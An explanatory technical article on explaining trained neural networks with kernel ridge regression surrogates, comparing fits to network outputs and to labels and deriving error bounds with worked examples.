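# Explaining a trained neural network with kernel ridge regression fitted to its own outputs

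## The surrogate and the ideas it rests on

Kernel ridge regression is a statistical method that predicts the output for a new input by comparing it with known examples. Each example contributes its similarity to the new input, multiplied by a weight determined during fitting. Users ordinarily fit the regression to the correct answers for the known examples. If they fit it to a trained neural network's answers instead, it becomes a model of the network. A simpler model that imitates a trained network so that people can inspect it in the network's place is called a surrogate.

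The need for one comes from the form in which a network exists. Its behaviour depends entirely on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and anyone who holds them can run the network on any input. But the list of numbers explains very little. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, worked with text classifiers of 1,602,257 parameters each, which is tiny by current standards, and reading down such a list would tell nobody why one comment counted as toxic and another did not. A record of the network's answers is easier to read, but it covers only the inputs somebody tried, and it does not show which of them the network handles alike. A kernel surrogate has the form

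g(x) = α₁k(x,x₁) + α₂k(x,x₂) + … + αₙk(x,xₙ)

where k scores the similarity of two inputs and αᵢ is the weight on example xᵢ. This sum comes apart, and each term belongs to one example that a person can look at.

### Surrogates before kernels

Researchers have used one model to explain another since at least the 1990s, when they extracted if-then rules and decision trees from trained networks. In the 2000s, researchers working on model compression trained small models on the outputs of large ones, mostly to save computing. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, classify the explanatory branch of this work as model distillation. In this approach, researchers train a separate "white-box" model to mimic the network's input-output behaviour, then interpret that model.

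*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known form of the approach. To explain how a text classifier labels one document, LIME makes many variants by deleting words at random, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero word weights, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. The linear model is fitted to the classifier's outputs, not the true labels. The paper tests LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy score.

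A LIME surrogate is valid only near the input it explains, so each new input needs its own surrogate. A kernel surrogate is meant to be a single model for all inputs, but its terms are similarities to examples, which take more work to interpret than weights on words.

### From a similarity score to a closed form

A kernel is a function k(x,x') that measures how similar two inputs are and equals an inner product of their feature vectors, k(x,x') = φ(x)·φ(x'), where φ(x) is a list of numbers describing x. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example exp(−‖x − x'‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Its feature vectors are infinitely long, but the computation needs only the kernel values. For n examples, these values form the n-by-n kernel matrix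 K, whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ,xⱼ). Because k is an inner product, K is positive semidefinite, which means that cᵀKc is never negative for any vector c.

Every kernel has an associated function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains every function of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) where the coefficient vector w has finite length. The norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f. It can be used to measure complexity, because a function that varies in ways the kernel's features capture poorly needs a long w. The values of two functions f and h at x differ by at most ‖f − h‖ times the square root of k(x,x), so functions that are close in this norm also have close values.

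Now let F be the network's output, X the fitting set (the inputs x₁ to xₙ on which the surrogate is to match the network) and F(X) the column of outputs there. Kernel ridge regression picks the function g in the space that minimises

Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ))² + λ‖g‖²

The first term penalises disagreement with the network, and the second penalises complexity. The number λ, called the ridge, sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first.

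By the representer theorem, the best fit is a weighted sum of similarities to the n fitting examples, so the problem has only n unknowns even though the search space may have infinitely many dimensions. To prove this, we can write g(x) = w·φ(x) and split w into a combination of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has zero inner product with every φ(xᵢ), so it doesn't change g on the fitting set, but it makes w longer. The minimiser therefore has no such part, which gives w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ) and g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x,xᵢ), where k(x,xᵢ) is the similarity between x and xᵢ.

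Putting this form back into the objective gives the weights. On the fitting set g takes the values Kα, and ‖g‖² equals αᵀKα, so the quantity to minimise is ‖Kα − F(X)‖² + λαᵀKα. Setting its derivative to zero yields K[(K + λI)α − F(X)] = 0, which α = (K + λI)⁻¹F(X) solves. Hence

g(x) = k(x,X)(K + λI)⁻¹F(X)

with k(x,X) the row of similarities between x and the fitting examples. Kanagawa and colleagues prove the same formula with ordinary labels as targets. They average the squared errors where the objective above sums them, so their matrix is K + nλI, and a value of λ copied from one convention to the other will be off by a factor of n. Nothing in the algebra depends on where the targets come from.

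The formula is easiest to read from right to left. F(X) contains all the network outputs that the regression uses. The inverse matrix turns those outputs into example weights and corrects for overlap between examples. Suppose there are two fitting examples, each with similarity 1 to itself and ρ to the other, and the network outputs 1 on both. At λ = 0, each gets the weight 1/(1 + ρ). Both weights are 1 if the examples are unrelated (ρ = 0) and close to one half if they are near-duplicates, so a near-duplicate pair counts about as much as one example. A plain similarity-weighted sum would count the same evidence twice. Only k(x,X) involves the new input, so the weights can be computed once and reused for every prediction.

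On the fitting set, the ridge multiplies the component of the network's outputs along each eigenvector of K by κ/(κ + λ), where κ is the eigenvalue. The surrogate therefore keeps nearly all of a component when κ is much larger than λ and very little when κ is much smaller. When λ = 0 and K is invertible, the surrogate matches its targets exactly and has the smallest norm of any function in the space that does so.

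For a classifier, F is usually a logit, the raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. F(X) is then a table with one column per class, and if the classes share a kernel, the same inverse can be used for every column.

### Kernels taken from the network

Any kernel yields a surrogate, even one that compares raw pixels. But the analyst chooses a pixel kernel, and it has no particular connection to how the network works. The two kernels usually used are derived from the network itself.

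Most networks end in a linear layer, F(x) = w·h(x), where the vector h(x) is the output of the earlier layers. The last-layer kernel is the inner product h(x)·h(x'). Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) use its other common name, the conjugate kernel, in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. This kernel takes little compute, but it leaves out how the earlier layers compute h.

The empirical neural tangent kernel, or empirical NTK, compares inputs using the parameters of all layers. The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast the output at x changes as each parameter changes. The kernel is the inner product of two such gradients, k(x,x') = ∇F(x)·∇F(x'), evaluated at the trained parameters. A small training step of size η on the example x', with squared error and label y', moves the parameters by −η(F(x') − y')∇F(x'). To first order, this changes the output at x by −η(F(x') − y')k(x,x').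 Two inputs are therefore similar when correcting the network on one changes its output on the other. With several classes, each logit has its own gradient and the full matrix grows quickly, so there are variants that need less computation.

*Notes on Neural Tangent Kernels*, a set of worked toy models, uses the two-parameter network F(x) = w₂w₁x as an example. Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂x and w₁x, so the empirical NTK is (w₁² + w₂²)xx'. The last-layer kernel is w₁²xx', the contribution of w₂ alone. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the network computes 6x and its empirical NTK is 13xx'. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 6, it also computes 6x, but the kernel is 37xx'. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have different kernels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses in its definition that the empirical NTK depends on the parameters and on how the network is put together.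 With a ridge, the surrogates differ too. Fitted at the single input x = 1 with λ = 1, the first network's surrogate is about 5.57x and the second's is about 5.84x. At λ = 0, both are exactly 6x.

The same notes include a worked example of a single neuron with a quadratic response, F(x) = w₂(w₁x + b)², at w₁ = 1, b = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. Its empirical NTK gives k(1,1) = 77.0625, k(−1,−1) = 8.0625 and k(1,−1) = 0.5625. The network outputs 4.5 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = −1. Solving for the weights at λ = 0 gives 4/69, about 0.058, for both examples. The prediction at x = 0 is the sum of the similarities, 12.5625 and −3.9375 (kernel values can be negative), each multiplied by its weight. This gives 0.5, which matches the network's output. The surrogate equals the network at every x. Although the neuron has three parameters, one of its three gradient entries is a combination of the other two, so the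 function space has two dimensions. The network's function lies in that space, and two examples are enough to determine it.

Part of this carries over to large networks. If the final layer is linear, the entries of h(x) are the gradients with respect to the final weights, so F lies in the function space of its own last-layer kernel and in that of its own empirical NTK (given a constant entry in h if the layer has a bias). But a few thousand examples cannot determine a function in a space with millions of dimensions. The surrogate at λ = 0 is then a projection of F onto the part of the space that the fitting examples span, as Tsai and colleagues describe it. How much of F falls outside that part has to be measured.

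The use of these kernels to explain networks draws on two 2018 papers with different aims. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) wanted to trace predictions to training examples. They proved that if training includes a squared penalty on the last layer's weights and ends where the gradient for those weights is zero, every logit is a weighted sum of last-layer similarities to the training examples. For a network already trained without the penalty, they refit the last layer to the network's own outputs instead of the labels. They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, with the CIFAR-10 photographs. The refit took less than a minute, and its outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's on both training and test images. The close match is not very surprising, since the original was already linear in the same features.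 Their loss compared class probabilities, so the weights had no closed form, but the sum has the same form as g. Tsai and colleagues later extended the method to any kernel, including the empirical NTK.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how networks train, not to build a surrogate. They proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel settles to a fixed form at the start of training and stays constant while the network learns.

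### Three uses of the same algebra

With labels y in place of F(X), the formula is a method for predicting data. The user picks whatever kernel works, possibly one unrelated to any network, and judges the result by its error on new cases.

The second use is to predict what function a network will learn before training it. Here the kernel is the tangent kernel at the random starting parameters, and the targets are again labels. For an infinitely wide network trained to completion on squared error, the formula at λ = 0 gives the final function, apart from a term that depends on the random start. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 alignment research programme, illustrates why this might be useful with an agent that learns to reach a coin always placed at the end of a level. Both "go to the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training data, so which one the agent learns depends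 on the network's built-in biases. The kernel describes those biases mathematically, but according to the post, this description is so far of little help with questions like whether a network is deceptive.

The third use is to describe a network that already exists, and it is the one that makes g a surrogate. The kernel is computed from the trained network, and g is judged by its fidelity, which is how closely it matches F on inputs outside the fitting set. The theory of infinitely wide networks does not guarantee this match, because it covers the lazy regime, in which parameters barely move during training. Lin (2025) states in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that the networks studied there fall outside this regime, and calls the use of the kernel to interpret them a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture".

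Published work often mixes these uses. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) set out to interpret an existing network that uses a compound's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. But they fitted their kernel ridge regression to measured temperatures rather than to the network's outputs. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvin. The regression's was 2.24 kelvin with the trained network's empirical NTK and 21.7 kelvin with the kernel from before training, so most of the kernel's predictive value came from training. Two models can have the same average error and still disagree about individual compounds, so the similar errors don't show how closely the regression follows the network.

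## Whether to fit the network's outputs or the labels

Kaplan and colleagues could have fitted their regression to the measured temperatures or to the network's predictions of them. The same formula works for both, but the resulting models describe different things. An output-fitted surrogate uses the network's outputs as its regression targets, while a label-fitted surrogate uses the correct labels.

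### The surrogate as a projection

Tsai and colleagues reached the output-fitted version by asking how to divide a prediction fairly among examples. Each fitting example xᵢ gets a share of the network's output F(x). They start with five axioms, including that the shares vary continuously with x and that an example with no share in its own prediction has no share in any other. They prove from these that each share must equal αᵢk(x,xᵢ), where k is a kernel and the weight αᵢ is the same for every x. A sixth axiom, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to F(x), which is possible only if F is a weighted sum of the kernel functions k(·,x₁), …, k(·,xₙ). Otherwise, the closest substitute is the projection of F onto the span of those functions. They find it by regressing on F(X), the network's outputs at the fitting examples, with a penalty on the norm of the fitted function. With squared error,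 this is kernel ridge regression. The definition uses no labels, and the fitting examples need not come from the network's training data.

When the surrogate g is fitted to the outputs of the network F, the example weights satisfy (K + λI)α = F(X). Here Kα is the column of the surrogate's outputs on the same examples. If λ > 0, the weight on each example is therefore the network's output minus the surrogate's output, divided by λ: αᵢ = (F(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))/λ.

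Tsai and colleagues also offer a shortcut that skips the regression. They replace the surrogate's output with the network's, and the network's output with the label, so for squared error the weight becomes proportional to yᵢ − F(xᵢ). They justify this by arguing that a large network usually fits its labels closely. But the weights then depend on the labels and approach zero as the fit becomes perfect. The result is not a projection of F, although it did somewhat better than the projection in their deletion experiments.

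### Where the two fits part

The formula is linear in its targets. Subtracting the label-fitted prediction at x from the output-fitted one therefore leaves

k(x,X)(K + λI)⁻¹(F(X) − y)

which is a third kernel ridge regression, fitted to the network's errors. If the network reproduces every label in the fitting set, the two surrogates are the same function. A regression network trained to nearly zero error comes close to this on its own training inputs. The surrogates part where the network errs, or where it overrides a wrong label. They also part for almost any classifier fitted through its logits, because logits have no upper limit. A classifier that gets every example right may still output 12 where the label is 1.

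A case with two fitting examples shows how much the fit can depend on whether it uses outputs or labels. Each example has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The network outputs 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, while the labels are 1 and −1, so either the network or the label is wrong about the second example. A new input has similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.6 to the second. The fits at λ = 0 are as follows.

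| Targets | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Prediction at the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network outputs (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Labels (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Outputs minus labels (0, 1.5) | −1 | 2 | 0.4 |

The output-fitted surrogate gives the second example no weight, because its similarity to the first example (0.5) times the first example's weight (1) already equals the network's output there (0.5). In the label fit, the second example subtracts 1.2 from the prediction at the new input. An analyst who treated the label fit as a description of the network would report a strong negative influence from an example whose label the network doesn't reproduce. The label fit also doubles the first example's weight to offset the second, even though the network's output matches the label on the first example.

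### Why the network lies within the kernel's reach

With a linear last layer, F lies in the function space of its own empirical NTK. This is the strongest reason for fitting outputs, because the regression is then looking for a function that the space is certain to contain. A single fixed vector proves it. Write F(x) = w·h(x) + b and list the parameters with w and b at the end, so that the gradient at x is (…, h(x), 1), where the dots stand for the derivatives with respect to the earlier layers. The inner product of v = (0, …, 0, w, b) with the gradient is

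v·∇F(x) = w·h(x) + b = F(x)

This holds exactly for a network of any width, however far training has moved the parameters. It also bounds the norm of F by √(‖w‖² + b²), which anyone with the parameters can compute. With several classes, the argument applies to each logit separately, using that logit's row of final weights. It doesn't apply to probabilities, because they are nonlinear functions of the logits.

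Discussions of these kernels often add further conditions. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) say that approximating a logit by kernel ridge regression depends on training near the lazy regime, fast-decaying kernel eigenvalues and labels that line up with the dominant eigendirections. But F needs only a linear last layer to belong to the function space. The decay of the eigenvalues affects how many examples it takes to determine F within that space.

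An error bound makes this precise. At λ = 0 the surrogate's prediction is Σᵢ cᵢF(xᵢ), with coefficients c = K⁻¹k(X,x). Since F(x) = v·φ(x), where φ is the feature vector, the error is

F(x) − g(x) = v·(φ(x) − Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ))

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The squared length of the bracket works out as k(x,x) − k(x,X)K⁻¹k(X,x), and choosing the shortest possible v gives

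|F(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖F‖ √(k(x,x) − k(x,X)K⁻¹k(X,x))

Kanagawa and colleagues present this as a well-known result on interpolation, where the square root is called the power function. It measures the distance from the features of x to the nearest weighted sum of the fitting examples' features. It is zero on the fitting set and grows as inputs become less like the fitting examples. It depends only on the kernel and the inputs, so an analyst can compute it before fitting anything.

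Only the part of F outside the span contributes to the error, so replacing ‖F‖² in the bound with that part's squared norm, ‖F‖² − F(X)ᵀK⁻¹F(X), tightens it. In the two-point example, if the new input has similarity 1 to itself, the power function there is 0.55. If ‖F‖² is 2, the first bound allows an error of 0.78 around the prediction of 0.8, and the tighter one allows 0.55. For a large network, either bound may exceed the whole range of the outputs and so not guarantee accuracy, but the power function still ranks inputs by how little the fitting set constrains the surrogate there.

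Labels have no such bound, because they need not come from a function in the kernel's function space. Two nearly identical inputs can have opposite labels, and only a function with a very large norm can fit both exactly.

The distance between the surrogate's outputs and the network's also helps bound how unfaithful an explanation based on the surrogate can be to the network. In *Distill n' Explain*, Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear surrogate to the outputs of a graph neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph. They then explained individual predictions by finding the nodes that mattered to the surrogate. They measure an explanation's unfaithfulness by how much a model's output changes when the graph is weighted by the explanation. If the surrogate's outputs lie within α of the network's, their bound on unfaithfulness to the network is the bound for the surrogate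 plus 2α. A surrogate fitted to the labels also has an α, but the fitting is not designed to make α small.

### How hard the targets are for a kernel

In *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023) call YᵀK⁻¹Y the supervision complexity of the targets Y for a kernel. The quantity F(X)ᵀK⁻¹F(X) in the tighter bound is therefore the supervision complexity of F(X). Supervision complexity equals the squared norm of the regression's solution at λ = 0. The 2023 paper uses it to bound the error rate of a kernel classifier, and the bound gets worse as the complexity grows.

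In the two-point example, the outputs have complexity 1 and the labels have complexity 4. The kernel matrix has eigenvalue 1.5 for the direction (1, 1), in which the values at the two points move together, and 0.5 for (1, −1), in which they move apart. The outputs lie mostly along (1, 1), but the labels lie entirely along (1, −1), and fitting such different values at two similar inputs requires a function with a large norm.

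The membership proof implies that the complexity of a network's logits under its own empirical NTK is bounded, however many examples are used for fitting. The surrogate at λ = 0 is a projection of F, so its squared norm can't exceed ‖w‖² + b². Harutyunyan and colleagues show that the complexity of random labels instead concentrates around a multiple of the trace of K⁻¹. That trace grows at least in proportion to the number of examples if the values k(x,x) stay below a fixed limit.

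The cap does not hold under another network's kernel. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional student network, LeNet-5x8, on a two-class version of the CIFAR-100 photographs. They measured complexity with the student's own tangent kernel at successive stages of its training. Early on, the outputs of a fully trained teacher, a ResNet-56, were as complex for the student as random labels. After they corrected for the size of the targets, the teacher's outputs were less complex than the true labels. How easy outputs are to fit therefore depends on which network's kernel is used, which is a reason to take the surrogate's kernel from the network it explains.

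The same paper examines temperature, a number τ that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. Raising it makes the targets softer. On the full 100-class task, the student reached 47.3% accuracy when trained on labels, 50.1% on the ResNet-56's probabilities at τ = 1 and 59.9% at τ = 4. The teacher's accuracy was 72.0%. Higher temperature lowers supervision complexity, partly just by shrinking the targets. The shrinking doesn't matter for a kernel surrogate, because halving every target halves every weight and leaves their proportions unchanged. The rest of the effect comes from a change in the shape of the targets, so the surrogate describes a softened version of the network.

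### Why the ridge should be small

When the regression is fitted to labels, the ridge keeps it from reproducing noise. A network run in deterministic mode always returns the same output for the same input, so a fit to its outputs has no noise to smooth away. Some ridge may still be necessary because near-duplicate examples make K nearly singular, but any more than that only moves the surrogate away from the network. In the two-point example, a ridge of 0.5 lowers the output-fitted prediction from 0.8 to 0.575 and raises the second example's weight from 0 to 0.125.

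Training has often already shrunk the network's outputs once, through a penalty on the parameters or early stopping. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyzed repeated shrinkage. They fit a kernel model to labels, then repeatedly refit it to its own outputs. Each round multiplies every component by its ridge factor κ/(κ + λ). Borup and Andersen (2023), in *Self-Distillation for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification*, write the outcome as a product of the matrices K(K + λI)⁻¹, one per round, each with its own λ. For the two-point kernel at λ = 0.5, the factors are 0.75 and 0.5, so after five rounds the model keeps 24% of the component along (1, 1) and 3% of the one along (1, −1). Components with small eigenvalues shrink fastest, so the model first loses any fine distinctions it drew between similar inputs.

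Mobahi and colleagues hold the allowed training error constant across rounds, rather than the ridge. As the targets shrink, the zero function eventually falls within that error, and the solution collapses to zero. In a toy problem with eleven noisy points on a sine curve, the first refits improved the curve, later ones flattened it, and the model collapsed after the fourth fit. ResNet image classifiers behaved similarly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their accuracy on the original training labels dropped over the rounds, while test accuracy rose at first and then declined. If each round fits its targets exactly, refitting doesn't change the solution.

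Suppose training the network amounted to kernel ridge regression on the labels with ridge λ₀, so that F(X) = K(K + λ₀I)⁻¹y. A surrogate fitted to the outputs with λ = 0 then has the weights K⁻¹F(X) = (K + λ₀I)⁻¹y, which are the network's own. With a positive ridge, it shrinks the outputs a second time. A surrogate fitted to the labels recovers these weights only if λ = λ₀. The two kinds of surrogate therefore need different ridges, and a comparison that uses one value for both may put one of them at a disadvantage.

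Additional shrinkage can make a model more accurate, so papers on distillation often treat it as a benefit. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) proves that a ridge model retrained on the best mix of labels and its own predictions is more accurate than the original at every λ where a small change in λ would alter the error. The predictions get positive weight in the mix if a larger λ would have lowered the error, and negative weight if a smaller λ would have. This gain does not help someone explain a network, because a surrogate that is more accurate than the network must disagree with it somewhere.

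### Logits or probabilities

For a classifier, "the network's outputs" can mean logits or probabilities. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) argued for logits when training shallow networks to imitate deep ones. In its example, a classifier produces the logits 10, 20 and 30, which give probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student network trained on these probabilities mainly fits the third class and tends to learn little about how the first two differ. The logits −10, 0 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, so training on probabilities also loses the difference between the two sets of logits. Regression on logits with squared error outperformed the other losses Ba and Caruana tried, including squared error on probabilities. A 2016 follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, used logits for the same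 reason.

Kernel surrogates have two more reasons to use logits. The membership proof covers them, and fitting them with squared error keeps the closed form. Ba and Caruana's second example is less persuasive here, because its two sets of logits differ by a constant added to every class, which doesn't affect any prediction. The constant does little harm to the fit. If all classes share one kernel and one ridge, subtracting the average logit from each row of F(X) before the fit has the same effect as subtracting the average from each row of the surrogate's outputs afterwards.

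A more serious drawback is that squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever the logit. An error of 5 on a logit of 25 adds as much to the loss as an error of 5 on a logit of 2, though only the second can flip a two-class decision with its threshold at zero. An analyst interested in decisions near the boundary may therefore prefer to fit probabilities and accept that the guarantee no longer applies.

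### Fitting on inputs without labels

An output fit can use any input the network accepts. This matters most when the network fits its training labels closely, because F(X) and y are then nearly equal on the training inputs, and an output fit on those inputs is almost the same as a label fit. Other inputs are needed to show what the network does beyond reproducing its labels.

Ba and Caruana found fresh inputs valuable. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they added a million unlabelled images from a larger collection and used the deep networks' outputs as targets. For the speech corpus TIMIT they had no unlabelled recordings, so they reused the training inputs without their labels. They report that this widens the gap between imitator and original on test data, because a network is most likely to have overfitted at its own training points. Even so, a shallow network with about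 8,000 hidden units had a phone error rate of 21.6% when trained to imitate an ensemble of deep networks, compared with 23.1% when trained on the labels and 18.5% for the ensemble itself. Ba and Caruana suggest that the ensemble's outputs were easier to learn than the labels partly because the ensemble had filtered out some wrong labels.

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies a ridge student trained only on a teacher's predictions for fresh inputs, possibly from a different distribution. On a dataset about blog posts, the student sometimes predicted better than its teacher and sometimes much worse, depending on the ridge penalty. The paper's analysis also contains an identity that applies to any surrogate. The mean squared difference between teacher and student is R + R′ − 2C, where R is the teacher's mean squared error on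 the labels, R′ is the student's, and C is the average product of their two errors. If both have error R, this difference can range from 0, when they make the same errors, to 4R, when their errors are equal and opposite.

The same paper proves that the best mixture of teacher and student can't be determined from the teacher's outputs and unlabelled inputs alone, but can be determined from a small labelled sample. Similarly, a surrogate fitted to a network's outputs can show what the network computes on millions of inputs without indicating whether those outputs are correct.

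### What only a label fit can test

Fitting the network's outputs has advantages, but it is a weaker test than fitting the labels because the regression receives the answers it is supposed to explain. With enough fitting inputs, even a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels can match any continuous function on a bounded region. A close match therefore shows that the kernel can express the network's function, but it is poor evidence that the kernel describes how training produced that function.

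A label fit can supply that evidence because it is fitted to the same labels as the network, without using the network's outputs as targets. If its predictions on new inputs agree with F, regression with this kernel reproduces what training did with the labels. Engel and colleagues also fitted their surrogates to labels. Kaplan and colleagues conclude from their label fit that the trained kernel encodes "a substantial fraction of the learned representation", and an output fit couldn't have supported that claim in the same way.

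The test is still not entirely independent of the labels when the kernel comes from the trained network, because the kernel already contains information about them. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the tangent kernel matrix on the training examples aligns with the training labels as training proceeds, so they measured supervision complexity on 4,096 test examples.

The choice also depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses the same choice for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. For a loan applicant who wants to know why the model made its decision, Shapley values that explain the model itself were better at finding changes that altered the prediction. A biologist may instead want to know which variables drive a natural process. In a test with a sparse model of biological data, a version that accounts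 for correlations in the data recovered more of the true variables.

Studies of surrogate models sometimes blur the difference between matching a network's outputs and predicting the labels. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures the gap for linear surrogates using R², the share of variance that a model accounts for. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78.

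Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to nonlinear parts of its function that a linear surrogate can't capture. That explains the fall from 0.87 to 0.78, but not why the linear model fitted to the costs, which lacks those parts too, does better than the surrogate. Linear regression, like kernel ridge regression, is linear in its targets, so the two linear models differ by a linear fit to the network's errors. If both were least-squares fits on data like the test data, this fit would account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of the 0.13 that the network gets wrong. A linear correction would then raise the network's score to about 0.98. Medical costs are hardly that predictable, so some of the gap between the two linear models probably comes from sampling or from details of the fitting. The gap's exact size doesn't affect the more general finding that a surrogate can follow a network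 closely and still be a poor model of the data.

Eshbaugh's second test used California house prices. The models were trained on the middle 80% of districts by income and tested separately on that range and the two tails. In the middle range, the surrogate matched the network at about 0.65, and its root-mean-square error on the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the top tenth, the match was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. The network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927, while the surrogate, a less flexible linear model, happened to extrapolate better. In the bottom tenth, the match fell to 0.289, but the surrogate's error was 0.128 higher than the network's, a smaller gap than in the middle range despite the worse match. An analyst who used the match to judge reliability would therefore have been wrong about both tails.

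When labels are available, a researcher can fit both the outputs and the labels. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) audits a black-box system, such as a lender's risk-scoring model, by fitting one transparent model to its scores and a second to the real outcomes, such as defaults. Both models are of the same class and use the same data and features, so differences between them indicate where the scores depart from the outcomes. With kernel ridge regression, the comparison is exact, and it takes little extra computation because both fits use the same inverse matrix. Their difference is the regression on the network's errors. In the two-point example, this regression has weights of −1 and 2, which identify the point the network got wrong or overrode. The subtraction is meaningful only if outputs and labels are on the same scale. For a classifier with logits of 12 and labels of 1, most of the difference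 would come from the units.

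## When a trained network behaves like a kernel machine

A network trained on labels and a kernel regression fitted to the same labels can make different predictions on new inputs. Theorists have proved that the two agree in the lazy regime, where training changes the parameters so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation. Most networks in use fall outside that regime, so some researchers have looked for exact kernel formulas that cover ordinary training, and others have tested whether the kernel computed after training is a good enough substitute.

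### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Let θ₀ be the random starting parameters and F₀ the function the network computes with them. For parameters θ close to θ₀, the output is approximately

F(x) ≈ F₀(x) + ∇F₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in θ, though it may be a complicated function of x. Suppose we train this linear model, rather than the network, by gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors. The first section worked out, to first order, how a training step on one example changes the output at another input. For a linear model that result is exact, and a step of size η on all the examples together changes the output at x by

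−η k₀(x,X)(F(X) − y)

Here k₀ is the tangent kernel at θ₀, and K₀ is its matrix on the training inputs X. A linear model's gradients with respect to its parameters don't change during training, so its tangent kernel stays equal to k₀. Each step multiplies the vector of training errors, F(X) − y, by I − ηK₀, so after t steps the errors are (I − ηK₀)ᵗ(F₀(X) − y).

To find the final output at x, we add up the changes from all the steps. The sum contains the geometric series η(I + (I − ηK₀) + (I − ηK₀)² + …), which equals K₀⁻¹ if every eigenvalue of I − ηK₀ lies strictly between −1 and 1. A small enough η ensures this when K₀ is invertible. The trained model is then

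F(x) = F₀(x) + k₀(x,X)K₀⁻¹(y − F₀(X))

*Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) includes the same derivation for a kernel model with ridge λ that starts from zero. Training then converges to the regression with K + λI in place of K.

The formula is label-fitted kernel regression with a correction for the random start. It fits the labels minus the initial outputs, then adds the initial function back. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, keep this correction in their general solution and drop it only where the initial outputs are near zero. The correction can change predictions considerably. In the two-point example from the previous section, the regression on the labels (1, −1) predicted 0.4 at the new input. If the starting function outputs 0.3 and 0 on the two examples and −0.1 at the new input,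 the trained model outputs 0.1 instead.

Stopping early has an effect similar to adding a ridge. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηκ)ᵗ of the initial error remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ. The two-point kernel has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so with η = 0.5, three steps leave 1.6% of the error along (1, 1) and 42% along (1, −1).

### What makes the approximation exact

The description so far is of a linear model. A real network matches it only if its gradients barely change during training, which can happen when the network is very wide. For example, the network F(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_N b_N)x/√N has N pairs of weights, and its tangent kernel is xx' times the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ². With one pair and a = b = 1, the network computes x and has the kernel 2xx'. Training it to compute 2x raises both weights to √2, which doubles the kernel to 4xx'.

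If there are 10,000 pairs, every weight is 1 or −1, and half the products aⱼbⱼ are negative, the network computes zero and its kernel is again 2xx'. To raise the output by x, gradient descent has to change each weight by only about 0.5%, and the kernel ends at about 2.0001xx'. The many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output but barely change the kernel.

Jacot and colleagues proved the general version for infinitely wide networks. The result depends on the factor 1/√N, which keeps the output moderate while the individual weights stay large compared with their changes during training. With other scalings, such as very small initial weights, the kernel can change even at infinite width. The training steps also have to be small. In the experiments in *Is deeper better?* (2020), the test error of wide networks approached the kernel's at low learning rates but differed from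 it at the rates that worked best.

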